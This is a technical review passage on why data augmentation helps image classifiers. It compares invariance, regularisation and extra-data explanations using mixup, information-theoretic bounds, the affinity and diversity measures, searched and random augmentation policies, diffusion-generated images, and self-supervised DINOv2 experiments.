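Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, studied networks in which training changes only the last layer, rather than linear models on pixels. The earlier layers are frozen or have random weights, so they supply a fixed set of features. Lin and colleagues had bounded the error up to constant factors. Morisset and colleagues derived a formula for its value when the number of features grows at most in proportion to the number of examples.

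The formula is simplest when the features match the true relationship, the labels stay fixed and the transform leaves the features unchanged on average. The trained weights are then close to

$$\bar\theta=\big(b\,\Sigma+\alpha\bar\Lambda+\lambda I\big)^{-1}b\,\Gamma,$$

and the test error is close to

$$(1+\delta)\big[(\bar\theta-\theta_*)^\top\Sigma\,(\bar\theta-\theta_*)+\sigma^2\big].$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, $\Gamma$ describes how each feature varies with the target, $\theta_*$ is the vector of true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the targets. The numbers $b$ and $\delta$ correct for the finite training set. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the strength of an ordinary ridge penalty, and $\alpha$, the share of the loss that comes from augmented data. Augmentation enters through $\bar\Lambda$, the average covariance of the features between views, which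 acts as a second ridge penalty with a different strength in each direction. Augmentation helps most when this second penalty is large in directions that carry no signal and small along $\theta_*$.

Morisset and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on a reconstruction task with MNIST. They removed a 5 × 5 patch from the centre of each digit and trained models to predict its 25 pixels from the other 759. Noise, random masking and a mixture of the two all beat plain ridge regression when training data were scarce. Most of the gain came from lower variance, meaning that the predictions depended less on which training images the model was given. Bias, the systematic part of the error, rose only slightly.

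This is more favourable to augmentation than the warnings of Lin and colleagues about regression, probably because the assumptions differ. Lin and colleagues assume that the target is a linear function of the model's inputs, so any distortion from augmentation adds error to a model that could have been right. In the synthetic tests, Morisset and colleagues deliberately gave the model the wrong features, so its bias was already large, and augmentation added little to it except at unrealistic strengths. The second setting is more realistic for image models, which are unlikely to start with perfect features.

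The formula matches the simulations more closely than its proven error bound guarantees. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ but grows as $\lambda^{-9/2}$, which is a factor of a billion at $\lambda=0.01$. The formula still matched the simulated errors well at that setting, so the evidence for it at practical values of $\lambda$ comes mainly from the simulations. Morisset and colleagues note that developers cannot yet use the result to predict whether an augmentation will help on a particular dataset.

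### What mixup penalises

Mixup needs a separate argument because it blends the labels as well as the images. Let $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the model's error on a training example. For a blend of two examples, the error is

$$f(\tilde x)-\tilde y=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j+\big[f(\tilde x)-\lambda f(x_i)-(1-\lambda)f(x_j)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets measures how far the model's output departs from a straight line between its outputs for the two originals. It is zero for a linear model, so with squared loss, random pairs and a constant term in the model, mixup has the same best solution as ordinary training and does not regularise the model.

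By contrast, a network that has memorised the training set has errors $r_i$ and $r_j$ of zero, so its mixup loss is the average square of the bracket. Suppose it outputs 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between them. If all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely, its average squared loss on the blends is 1/12, whereas a network whose output rises linearly from 0 to 1 has a loss of zero. Mixup therefore penalises bends and jumps between training examples. To memorise one mislabelled photograph, a network needs a sharp bump in its output around that photograph, which raises its loss on blends with other images.

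Cross-entropy also penalises confident predictions on blends of different classes. For a blend that is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives exactly those probabilities. A model that is 99% sure of "dog" has a loss of 1.39. When both originals have the same label, the target is the same everywhere on the line between them, so a model can keep its abrupt jumps between classes without increasing its loss. This may be why mixing only images of the same class did not produce the gains that Zhang and colleagues found with mixed classes.

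### An information-theoretic bound

The algebra so far depends on particular models or losses. The 2026 bound from Bouyahia and colleagues applies to any learning algorithm, provided that the transforms form a group and that extreme losses are rare. It limits the expected gap between the loss on new, unaltered data and the loss on the augmented training set. With $n$ training examples and $k$ random transforms of each, the version they tested is

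$$|\text{gap}|\le R\Big(\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_Q)}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2I(Z_i;W)}+\frac{1}{nk}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^k\sqrt{2I^{Z_i}(T_j;W)}\Big).$$

$R$ reflects the spread of the loss, and for a loss between 0 and 1 it is 1/2.

The first term measures the distance between the original data distribution $P$ and the augmented distribution $P_Q$. It is zero if the transforms leave the distribution unchanged. Bouyahia and colleagues illustrate it with mean estimation for normally distributed data, where augmentation adds noise. By their formula, the noise contributes about $0.07R\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions if it has a tenth of the data's variance, and about $0.44R\sqrt d$ if it has the same variance as the data.

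The second term measures dependence on individual examples through $I(Z_i;W)$, the mutual information between a training example $Z_i$ and the trained parameters $W$. This is how much one could learn about the example by inspecting the model, and it is high for a model that memorises. Regularisation should reduce this term, because averaging over many views leaves less trace of any single image.

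The last term measures sensitivity to the choice of transforms. For a given image, $I^{Z_i}(T_j;W)$ is the information that the trained model retains about the transform $T_j$. This term is small if training with a different set of random crops would have produced much the same model.

Bouyahia and colleagues relate all three terms to the group diameter. Its exact definition is the average displacement under the random transforms for the image that moves most:

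$$\Delta=\sup_z\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\big[d(z,Tz)\big].$$

For the distribution shift, they prove $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le L\Delta/c$, where $L$ limits how fast the data's probability density changes among views of an image and $c$ is the lowest density in the augmented distribution. For sensitivity to transforms, if small changes to the input change the trained model only slightly, the bound on the mutual information grows in proportion to $\Delta$, or to $\Delta^2$ in a finite setting. Both bounds are zero when the transforms leave the images unchanged.

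The link to memorisation is looser. Bouyahia and colleagues prove that averaging over views cannot increase the information about an example if the data have the symmetry exactly, but they give no formula for the reduction in terms of $\Delta$. They argue, plausibly, that larger displacements usually reduce it more, so the trade-off between less memorisation and more distribution shift is only partly proved. The bound on the shift also requires the density never to fall below $c$, which is hard to justify for photographs, since almost every possible array of pixels looks like static.

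Bouyahia and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, with increasingly strong rotations and shifts. At strength 0.1, for example, they rotated each image by up to 1 degree and shifted it by up to a tenth of its width and height. The bound rose with strength and closely followed the measured gap. They write that moderate augmentation reduced the information about training examples, but they also report that the distribution shift dominated the bound and that the information terms stayed relatively stable. The tests therefore support the harm from distribution shift better than the regularising benefit. A small gap would not prove a benefit either, because heavy augmentation can narrow the gap just by raising the training loss.

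### How far the theory reaches

In a deep network, augmentation changes the features as well as the weights applied to them. Analyses of kernel and random-feature models hold the features fixed, so they omit this effect. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not hold exactly for deep networks, whose loss is not a convex function of the parameters. They still give a similar approximation for the layers above any point in a network, and they tested it by averaging LeNet's features over rotated views at different depths. In one case this cut computation by 30% and kept 92% of the accuracy gain from augmentation. Averaging before the first layer could perform as badly as training without augmentation.

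The approximation also assumes that augmentation changes the network's output only slightly. If the two outputs in the logistic example were 6 and −4 instead of 2 and 0, their average would still be 1, but the variance would rise to 25. The true average loss would be 2.01, while the approximation would give 2.77. A random crop that keeps 5% of a photograph can easily change a network's output this much, so the formula is at best a rough guide for standard ImageNet recipes.

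Evidence on deeper networks is less exact. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which augmentation reduced "rugosity", a measure of how rough a network's function is, but whether lower rugosity explains better generalisation remained open. Other researchers have linked augmentation to flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. The theory applies most directly when a developer freezes a trained network and fits only a new last layer with squared loss, because the random-feature result covers any frozen layers that meet its smoothness conditions.

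## The view that augmentation works as extra data

A model trained on more photographs usually makes fewer mistakes on new ones, and augmentation may help for the same reason. The argument goes back at least to 1992, when speech researchers wrote that their transformed data were close enough to the original data to effectively enlarge the training set (quoted in Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, *Affinity and Diversity*, 2020).

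Augmented images cannot literally be equivalent to extra data, because altered copies of one photograph vary less than separate photographs do, and Cutout and mixup produce unrealistic pictures. The strongest version of the view is that an altered image is more useful the closer it is to the images the model will process in use, and the more it differs from those the model has already trained on.

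### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues turned these two properties into numbers. Affinity measures how well a model trained without augmentation copes with augmented images. If $m$ is that model, $A$ its accuracy, $D_{\mathrm{val}}$ a set of held-out images and $D'_{\mathrm{val}}$ the same images after one random transform each, then

$$\text{affinity}=A(m,D'_{\mathrm{val}})-A(m,D_{\mathrm{val}}).$$

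If a model scores 90% on ordinary images and 75% on rotated ones, rotation has an affinity of −15 percentage points for that model. An affinity of zero means the transform does not affect the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that divides the two accuracies instead of subtracting them, which would give 0.83 here.

Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, and it measures how hard the augmented images are to fit. A high value means the augmentation kept producing images that the model had not learned to fit.

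Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, most of them single transforms. On CIFAR-10 they trained a small convolutional network ten times for each setting. Without augmentation, it reached 89.7% accuracy on test images. Neither affinity nor diversity alone was a good guide to which augmentations would improve on that. For example, cutout with a 16-pixel square and a 45-degree rotation applied half the time both raised accuracy by more than 2 points, despite affinities below −15 points. Together, the two measures predicted accuracy well. Accuracy was consistently higher with higher affinity among augmentations of similar diversity, and generally higher with higher diversity among those of similar affinity.

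A 60-degree rotation shows the trade-off between affinity and diversity. As Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised the probability of rotating each image from 10% to 90%, affinity fell linearly, but accuracy rose and then fell. They expect new photographs from the original source to have high affinity and high diversity, which would make real data the ideal that augmentation approximates.

The two measures are better at describing results than at predicting them. Measuring diversity requires a complete training run, after which the developer could simply measure the test accuracy. Diversity also doesn't distinguish this view from the previous one, because a training set that is hard to fit is also hard to memorise. A high training loss is not desirable in itself. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that maximising the loss without other constraints would end by erasing everything in the images.

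Antonia Marcu and Adam Prügel-Bennett object to affinity more directly. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021), they question the common assumption that the artefacts of mixing harm training. They argue that affinity describes what the unaugmented model has learned, so it penalises an augmentation for disrupting that model's biases even if those biases are bad. They compared mixup with FMix, which pastes irregular patches of one image into another. On CIFAR-10, FMix had lower affinity (−25.55 against −12.58) and lower diversity (0.34 against 0.41), yet it performed better. The counterexample is weak because in one of their comparisons the two methods scored 94.36% and 94.18%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

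Their experiments with images from a second dataset are harder to reconcile with the idea of extra data. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with pictures from FashionMNIST and kept only the CIFAR-10 label. FMix then reached 95.03% accuracy, against 94.36% when it mixed CIFAR-10 images with one another. Pictures of clothing add no new examples of the CIFAR-10 classes, so the gain cannot come from additional examples. The effect also depended on the method and the task. Blending the same clothing pictures into CIFAR-100 images with mixup cut accuracy from 74.68% to 66.40%.

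*DivAug* (2021) gives more weight to variety. It measures how much a model's predictions vary among views of the same image, which is close to the quantity in Dao and colleagues' variance penalty. As this measure rose, gains in test accuracy generally grew and affinity tended to fall. *DivAug* suggests that there may be an optimal balance between the two but does not identify it.

### Does the number of distinct images matter?

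If augmentation works as extra data, it should stop helping when it no longer increases the number of distinct images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this by transforming the whole CIFAR-10 training set once and training on the result, so that the network saw the same version of each image in every epoch. Almost every augmentation then gave lower accuracy than no augmentation. The exceptions were some versions of cropping, whose gains were smaller than the measurement error. Every random transform did worse in this fixed form than when the program transformed each image afresh every time it was used. This is the best evidence for the view, because the fixed sets contained the same kinds of distortion and lacked only new images.

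Another of their experiments supports this view. Mirroring every image adds no variety, because the network sees only the mirrored versions. But if the mirroring stops partway through training, the originals are new to the network. When the switch came at the right time, the network outperformed one trained throughout with the usual random flips. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training left the final accuracy above the baseline. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that other regularisers, such as a penalty on large weights, can also be switched off late in training without loss, so the timing effect is not evidence for the extra-data view alone.

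Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, ran the complementary test by keeping the original photographs and adding fixed copies. They trained a small residual network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and one altered copy of each. Its accuracy came close to that of a network trained on 50,000 separate photographs without augmentation. Under these conditions, an altered copy helped nearly as much as a new photograph, but this may not hold for other datasets or for the tenth copy of the same picture.

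Shen and colleagues think it unlikely that a network could learn an invariance from one extra view per image, and they take the result as evidence for a different explanation. That inference is open to doubt because one shifted copy with the same label already penalises the network for reacting to the shift, and training on 25,000 pairs repeats that penalty many times.

### From searched policies to random ones

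If augmentation helps by adding variety, a developer doesn't need to know which invariances a task has, and can instead try many combinations of transforms and keep those that raise accuracy on held-out images. AutoAugment, which Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google published in 2018, automated this search. Its policy consists of five sub-policies, and the program picks one at random for each image. A sub-policy applies two operations in turn, each with its own probability and strength. One sub-policy found for CIFAR-10 rotates the image slightly with probability 0.7 and then shifts it sideways with probability 0.3.

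Each operation slot in a policy has 1,760 possible settings, from 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities. A policy has ten slots, which allow $1760^{10}$, or about $3\times10^{32}$, combinations. AutoAugment searches them by reinforcement learning. A controller network proposes a policy, a small image classifier trains with it on a reduced dataset, and the classifier's validation accuracy is the reward used to adjust the controller. After about 15,000 proposals, AutoAugment combines the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies. On ImageNet, the combined policy raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 77.6%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues write that such searches could take thousands of GPU-hours.

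RandAugment, also from Cubuk's group, followed in 2019 and reduced the search to two numbers. For each image, the program draws $N$ operations at random from a set of 14 and applies them at one shared strength, $M$. With $N=2$ there are 196 possible sequences, all equally likely. The developer tries a modest grid of values for $N$ and $M$ on the actual model and dataset. This avoids AutoAugment's reliance on a small stand-in classifier, which can mislead because larger models and datasets turned out to need stronger augmentation. RandAugment matched AutoAugment's 77.6% accuracy on ResNet-50. On the much larger EfficientNet-B7, it reached 85.0%, against 84.4% for AutoAugment and 84.0% for ordinary crops and flips.

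TrivialAugment, which Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter introduced in 2021, removed the search. It applies one operation to each image and picks both the operation and its strength at random. With a wide range of strengths, ResNet-50 reached about 78.1% accuracy. Training schedules differed between these studies, so a lead of half a point does not show that TrivialAugment is the best method, but the compute-heavy search had added very little accuracy.

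This history supports explanations in which variety matters more than the exact choice of transforms, but it does not show that any set of transforms would work. Researchers had already chosen the operations and the permitted range of each, and later methods largely kept them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues observe that the less computationally intensive successors of AutoAugment inherited its diversity along with its search space. Random selection also cannot detect an operation that changes the correct label in a particular task.

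### How more data can bring out rare features

More images do not help much if they all show the same thing. Shen and colleagues argue that augmentation matters because it changes how often features appear and how easy they are to learn. In their example, a classifier learns to detect cows from pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most face right. The network may learn the grass and the right-facing cow, because they appear in so many images, and then memorise the few pictures that have neither. Random flips make left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones. Blurring weakens the texture of the grass, so the network is more likely to use the animal's shape.

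They proved a version of this for a two-layer network trained on artificial images made of patches. One patch holds a feature that indicates the label, and another holds strong random noise that differs between images. The network can fit an image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise, and once it has done one, training no longer pushes it to do the other.

The race comes down to two growth rates. Let $a$ be the network's response to a feature that appears in a share $\rho$ of the $n$ training images, and $b$ its response to the noise in one particular image. The feature has length 1 and the noise has length $\sigma$. In the simplest case that Shen and colleagues treat, and leaving out constants,

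$$\frac{da}{dt}=\rho\,a^2,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,b^2.$$

Every image that contains the feature contributes to its growth, whereas the noise has only one image behind it, hence the factor $1/n$. If the responses start at small values $a_0$ and $\sigma a_0$, they become large after times of about $1/(\rho a_0)$ and $n/(\sigma^3a_0)$. The network therefore learns the feature before it memorises the image only if

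$$\rho>\frac{\sigma^3}{n}.$$

With 10,000 images and $\sigma=8$, the threshold is $512/10{,}000$, or about 5%. If left-facing cows appear in only 1% of the images, they fall below the threshold, and the network memorises those 100 pictures without learning anything from them about other left-facing cows. Adding a mirrored copy of every picture gives 20,000 images, half of them facing left, and lowers the threshold to about 2.6%. The network now learns both directions. Most of the benefit comes from the rise in frequency from 1% to 50%, and little from doubling the dataset.

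Shen and colleagues prove that, without augmentation, the network can fit its whole training set while its test error is still about half the combined share of the rare features. If images with rare features make up half of the data, the network misclassifies about a quarter of the test set. With augmentation, the error is close to zero. The theorem assumes that augmentation makes all features equally common. This is generous, because a flip can turn a right-facing cow into a left-facing one, but no simple transform produces a cow seen from above. The theorem also applies only to the moment when the network first fits the training images, so a network trained without augmentation might still learn the rare features later.

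An experiment with real photographs supports the claim about misleading features. Shen and colleagues took the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and added a row of coloured noise to some of the images, in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. Moving only this row up or down by up to two pixels in each epoch improved accuracy on clean test images. This change taught the network nothing new about how cats and dogs can vary. The row's position still indicated the class, but it was harder to learn.

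In a further test on artificial data, adding extra examples of the most common type to a balanced dataset left accuracy unchanged or reduced it, unless the noise was very strong. These examples were new and correct, so the result considerably limits the view that augmentation works as extra data.

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, extended the theory to transforms that express no symmetry. They also use a two-layer network and images made of patches, but with common, rare and extremely rare features. Ordinary training learns only the common features and memorises noise for the rest. Cutout learns the rare ones too, because it sometimes removes the patch with the strongest noise. If it erases two of eight patches, about 21% of the views lose that noise but keep the useful feature, and the network cannot rely on the memorised noise in those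 views.

CutMix learns even the extremely rare features. Its labels reflect the number of patches from each image, so the network achieves the lowest loss when every patch, including any with rare features, contributes about equally to the output. Oh and Yun find that the network learns features and noise alike evenly, but the noise does little harm because it does not affect predictions on new images. Their analysis predicts that CutMix outperforms Cutout and that Cutout outperforms ordinary training, and Yun and colleagues measured the same order on ImageNet. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the same mechanism operates in real networks, which have many layers and learn from features that do not sit in separate patches.

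### Images from generative models

Fixed transforms cannot show a cow in a new pose or on a beach. Generative augmentation tries to supply such images, mostly with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, step by step, from training pictures that have had noise added. It can then make a new picture from pure noise and a caption, or start from a real photograph with some noise added, which keeps part of the original. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (2023) used the second method with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model, to make training images from a handful of real ones without further labelling.

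The strength setting determines how much of the photograph remains, from nearly all of it near 0 to almost none at 1. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) compared several methods, using a strength of 0.9 for four of them, and trained ResNet-50 from scratch on the results. The generators already produced reasonably faithful pictures of everyday classes such as beavers and wild boars. Fine-tuning them on the target dataset still noticeably improved accuracy, because it brought the statistics of the generated images closer to those of the real ones.

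Generated images work better when added to real images than when used in place of them. *AI-Generated Images as Data Source* (2023) reports that ImageNet classifiers trained only on synthetic images did worse than those trained on real ones. Adding images from a fine-tuned diffusion model to the real set substantially improved many different networks. In experiments that Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues at Google published in 2023, ResNet-50 reached 76.39% accuracy when trained on real images, 69.24% when trained on generated images and 78.17% when trained on both. The gain of 1.8 points is not much larger than the 1.3 points from RandAugment, which needs no generator.

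The source of such gains is also hard to identify. A generator such as Stable Diffusion has learned from an enormous collection of captioned pictures, so it brings in knowledge that the original training set did not contain. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) therefore compared synthetic images with the simple alternative of searching LAION-2B, the generator's own training collection, for real pictures relevant to the task. Training on the real pictures gave significantly better accuracy, partly because the synthetic ones contained visual artefacts and wrong content. Many earlier studies had missed this difference because they compared synthetic images made for the task with real images that had not been selected for it.

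Training the generator only on the classifier's own dataset is a fairer test of whether generation itself helps. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reviews the results, which are mixed. Images from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but helped a classifier of liver lesions. Images from diffusion models trained from scratch helped on CIFAR-10, microscope images of blood cells and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, though less than the same number of real images would have. Accuracy fell when researchers kept the training set the same size but replaced many real images with generated ones.

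Such comparisons need care when they simulate a shortage of data. If the classifier trains on only a tenth of the photographs but the generator has trained on all of them, the generated images contain information from the other nine tenths. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* avoids this by retraining the generator on each fraction of the data.

One cited study attributes the limited value of generated CIFAR-10 images to the generators leaving out rare kinds of picture. This fits Shen and colleagues' account, in which more examples of common features add little. If a generator produces mostly typical cows, few of its many new images are the kind a classifier lacks. Another cited study raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by correcting for such mismatches, aligning the generated images with the real ones and giving them different weights in training.

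Developers cannot always retrieve a generator's training images, because its owner may keep them private. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* calls synthetic data an exciting alternative in that case. A developer who uses synthetic data has to trust a generator that could contain a backdoor and whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

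## Which explanation the experiments support, and what happens as datasets grow

If augmentation works by teaching invariance, a network with the same invariance built in should gain just as much without augmentation. Transforms that match no symmetry in the data should not help. Most of the benefit should also disappear if training applies transforms without pushing the model towards equal outputs for the different versions of an image.

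The regularisation view predicts that building invariance into a network will not match the benefit of augmentation, because a network that ignores which way a cat faces can still memorise its training images. Irrelevant transforms should also help if they make memorising harder. The benefit of augmentation should shrink as the dataset grows and increase with the size of the model.

If augmentation works as extra data, its benefit should equal that of adding some number of real photographs. Fixed altered copies should give much of this benefit, and should gradually become redundant as real photographs are added. Unrealistic copies should help less than realistic ones.

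The regularisation and extra-data views both predict that augmentation helps less on large datasets, so a shrinking benefit does not show which of them is right. It is also only weak evidence against the invariance view, because a large enough dataset contains cats facing both ways, and a network could learn the symmetry from them. Experiments that remove one ingredient and keep the others are more informative.

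### How many photographs an augmentation is worth

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured how many extra photographs would help as much as augmentation. They used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but several times as many images. Removing duplicates and images that also appear in CIFAR-10 left 193,523 images for training and 10,000 for validation. They trained ResNet-18 on subsets of different sizes, always for 60,000 steps.

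They then fitted a curve of the form $f(x)=ax^{-c}+b$ to the validation accuracy, where $x$ is the number of training images. One curve, $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$, describes networks without augmentation, and another, $f_{\mathrm{aug}}$, describes networks with a particular augmentation. The exchange rate is

$$v(x)=f_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\mathrm{aug}}(x)\big)-x.$$

The inverse function gives how many images an unaugmented network would need to match the augmented network's accuracy. Subtracting $x$ gives the number of extra images.

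Suppose that accuracy without augmentation is $0.95-20/\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the number of training images. Then 10,000 images give 75% and 40,000 give 85%, so an augmentation that reaches 85% with 10,000 images is worth 30,000 extra images. If it reached 96%, no number of extra images would match it, because accuracy without augmentation never rises above 95%. The exchange rate between augmentation and extra images would then be undefined.

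With 50,000 images, TrivialAugment combined with flips and crops helped about as much as adding 100,000 images. This benefit fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips alone helped less on small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. The 350,000 figure is extrapolated from the fitted curve, since the largest training set had fewer than 200,000 images.

This pattern fits the earlier analysis of approximate symmetries. Flips produce realistic pictures, so they add little bias and stay useful for longer. Geiping and colleagues explain the result similarly, in terms of affinity (which they call consistency) and diversity.

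They also compared fixed sets of altered images with fresh random ones. The table shows the benefit of each augmentation on 48,000 CINIC-10 images as a multiple of the dataset size, so 2 means the network did as well as one trained on 96,000 unaltered images.

| Augmentation | One fixed view per image | Two fixed views | Four fixed views | New view every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
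| Random crops | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2.36 | 2.59 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 0.99 | 1.93 | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| Vertical flips | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 0.70 | 1.31 | 1.98 | about 4 |

The last value is at the edge of what Geiping and colleagues could measure. It corresponds to about 144,000 extra images, whereas the fitted curves give 100,000 at nearly the same dataset size, so these figures are rough. They also found that other types of curve and other training lengths changed the numbers but not the general pattern.

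The measured value of horizontal flips is close to the average number of distinct versions of each picture. With two random draws per picture, half the pictures appear in both orientations, so the average is 1.5, and the measured value is 1.55. When the training set contained each picture and its mirror image exactly once, the value was 1.89. A mirrored copy was therefore worth almost as much as a new photograph, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' result for one altered copy.

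Later versions of an image add much less than earlier ones. For random crops, the second version of each image added 0.92 of a photograph. The third and fourth added about 0.23 each, and the fifth to eighth added less than 0.05 each.

These results support the extra-data view, but the kind of copy matters as well as the number. Vertical flips produce exactly as many new images as horizontal ones but helped far less. Regularisation alone does not explain this difference, since mirroring an image in either direction should make it about equally hard to memorise. On 48,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a network trained with random horizontal flips did no better than one trained on 40% of the digits without augmentation.

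The exchange rate changes when the test images come from another source. CIFAR-10 pictures differ slightly from those in CINIC-10 because their makers processed them differently. When Geiping and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10, the exchange rate for TrivialAugment with flips and crops rose from about 4 to 7.6, though the higher figure is an extrapolation. On images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions, their fitted curve implies that no number of additional CINIC-10 photographs would help as much as this augmentation. Flips and crops alone made the network worse on those images, with an exchange rate below 1.

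### Flip-invariant networks and ten rotated pictures

Geiping and colleagues next tested whether invariance is enough by building three versions of ResNet-18 whose predictions don't change when an image is flipped horizontally. The first averages its predictions for an image and its mirror image, during both training and use. The second uses a fixed rule to choose one of the two orientations before processing the image. The third is an equivariant network.

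Without augmentation, all three invariant networks did better than an ordinary ResNet-18, so invariance accounts for part of the benefit of flips. On small and medium-sized datasets, however, an ordinary network with random flips did better than all three, and they caught up only as the number of images grew. The invariance view predicts no such gap, whereas regularisation explains both the gap and its disappearance, because memorisation matters most when data are scarce.

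The gap is also some evidence against the extra-data view. The network that averages its predictions processes the same mirrored pictures as the augmented one, yet it learned less from them. One plausible reason is that it only has to get the average right, whereas the augmented network has to classify each version correctly. The test covered one simple symmetry on small images, so the gap could differ for other transforms.

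In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues made a dataset whose symmetry they knew exactly. They picked one image from each CIFAR-10 class and rotated it by random angles. The network had to identify which of the ten images it was given. The test set contained the same ten images at angles not used in training.

Rotating a picture cannot mirror it or shift it sideways, so flips and crops produced images that could never occur in the test. Both still improved accuracy, and crops, which can produce many more different views than flips, improved it greatly. Crops also helped considerably when the test used rotated versions of other CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by its class.

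These results count against the view that a transform has to match a symmetry of the data. They also count against the strict form of the extra-data view, because the added pictures lay outside the source distribution. They favour regularisation as the explanation. However, the transforms may still have had some relevance to rotation. A small rotation moves each part of a picture a short distance, much as a shift does, so a network that tolerates shifts may also tolerate small rotations better. A transform that does not resemble rotation in this way would be a stricter test.

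### Gradient noise and flat minima

Random transforms could also regularise training by adding to the noise in the gradients, which already vary from batch to batch. Researchers associate this noise with flat minima, and flat minima with good performance on new data.

Geiping and colleagues measured the noise by pausing training every ten epochs and computing how much the gradient varied between batches. Without augmentation, the gradients were noisier at first, but the noise faded as the network fitted its training images. With random augmentation, it lasted much longer. They measured flatness as the average distance they could move the trained parameters in random directions before the loss on unaltered images reached 1.0, so a longer distance means a flatter minimum.

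For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random flips and crops raised the gradient noise at the end of training from 13.2 to 24.7 and the flatness of the minima from 11.4 to 16.3. Adding TrivialAugment raised them further, to 31.3 and 20.1. When Geiping and colleagues averaged the gradient over several views of the same image, which reduces the randomness, the noise fell and the minima became sharper. This held for all the augmentations they tried, which suggests that random sampling has an effect beyond the content of the images.

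Whether flatness causes the gain in accuracy is less clear. With four fixed views per image from flips and crops, flatness was 10.1, slightly lower than with no augmentation. Yet on CINIC-10, four fixed views gave about 70% of the gain from flips and crops. Flatter minima therefore cannot explain most of that gain, unless the two datasets behave very differently.

Two other results weaken the link. In a repeat on CIFAR-100 with a different network, MobileNetV2, random flips and crops barely changed either noise or flatness. And although flatness correlated strongly with how many extra photographs an augmentation was worth for every other method, it did not for TrivialAugment. Networks trained with TrivialAugment were flat at all dataset sizes, and Geiping and colleagues suggest they may be "artificially" flat.

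### Learning without labels

Labels complicate all these experiments, because giving two views of an image the same label always pushes the model towards the same output for both. With self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images, researchers can separate the effect of varied images from the effect of the pressure towards invariance.

In a joint-embedding method, the program makes two or more views of an image, and the network turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss is low when the embeddings of views from the same image match. The network could get a low loss by giving every image the same embedding, so each method includes a safeguard against this collapse. Researchers usually test the trained network by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its output, using labelled images.

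Augmentation seems essential in self-supervised learning because it determines what the network can use to match the views. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour and learn little about objects. If the program changes each crop's colours independently, that shortcut no longer works. The invariance explanation should therefore be strongest for self-supervised learning.

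Early experiments seemed to confirm it. SimCLR and BYOL, two joint-embedding methods from 2020, lost 27.6 and 13.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet-1k when researchers removed every transform except randomly resized crops. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues cite these figures from Richemond and colleagues and suspect that the losses came from the small scale of the experiments.

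Moutakanni and colleagues used DINOv2, a joint-embedding method from Meta that trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's. DINOv2 cuts two large and eight small crops from each image and trains the student so that its embedding of one crop matches the teacher's embedding of another. It also hides patches of the student's image and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's features for those patches.

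The table compares four ways of making the crops. For each, it gives the similarity between the network's embeddings of 16 augmented views of the same image (higher means more invariant) and the ImageNet-1k accuracy of a large vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images.

| Setting | How the views of one image differ | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Different crops, each with its own random colour change, blur and flip | 0.69 | 84.4% |
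| Shared | Different crops, all with the same random colour change, blur and flip | 0.64 | 84.0% |
| Crop + Resize | Different crops of random size, with no other change | 0.58 | 83.5% |
| Crop | Different crops at the same zoom, with no other change | 0.56 | 83.4% |

Shared is the most informative setting. The network trains on as wide a range of colours as in Original, but all the crops it has to match have the same colour change, so ignoring colour does not lower the loss. Shared should therefore do about as badly as Crop + Resize if invariance matters, and about as well as Original if variety matters.

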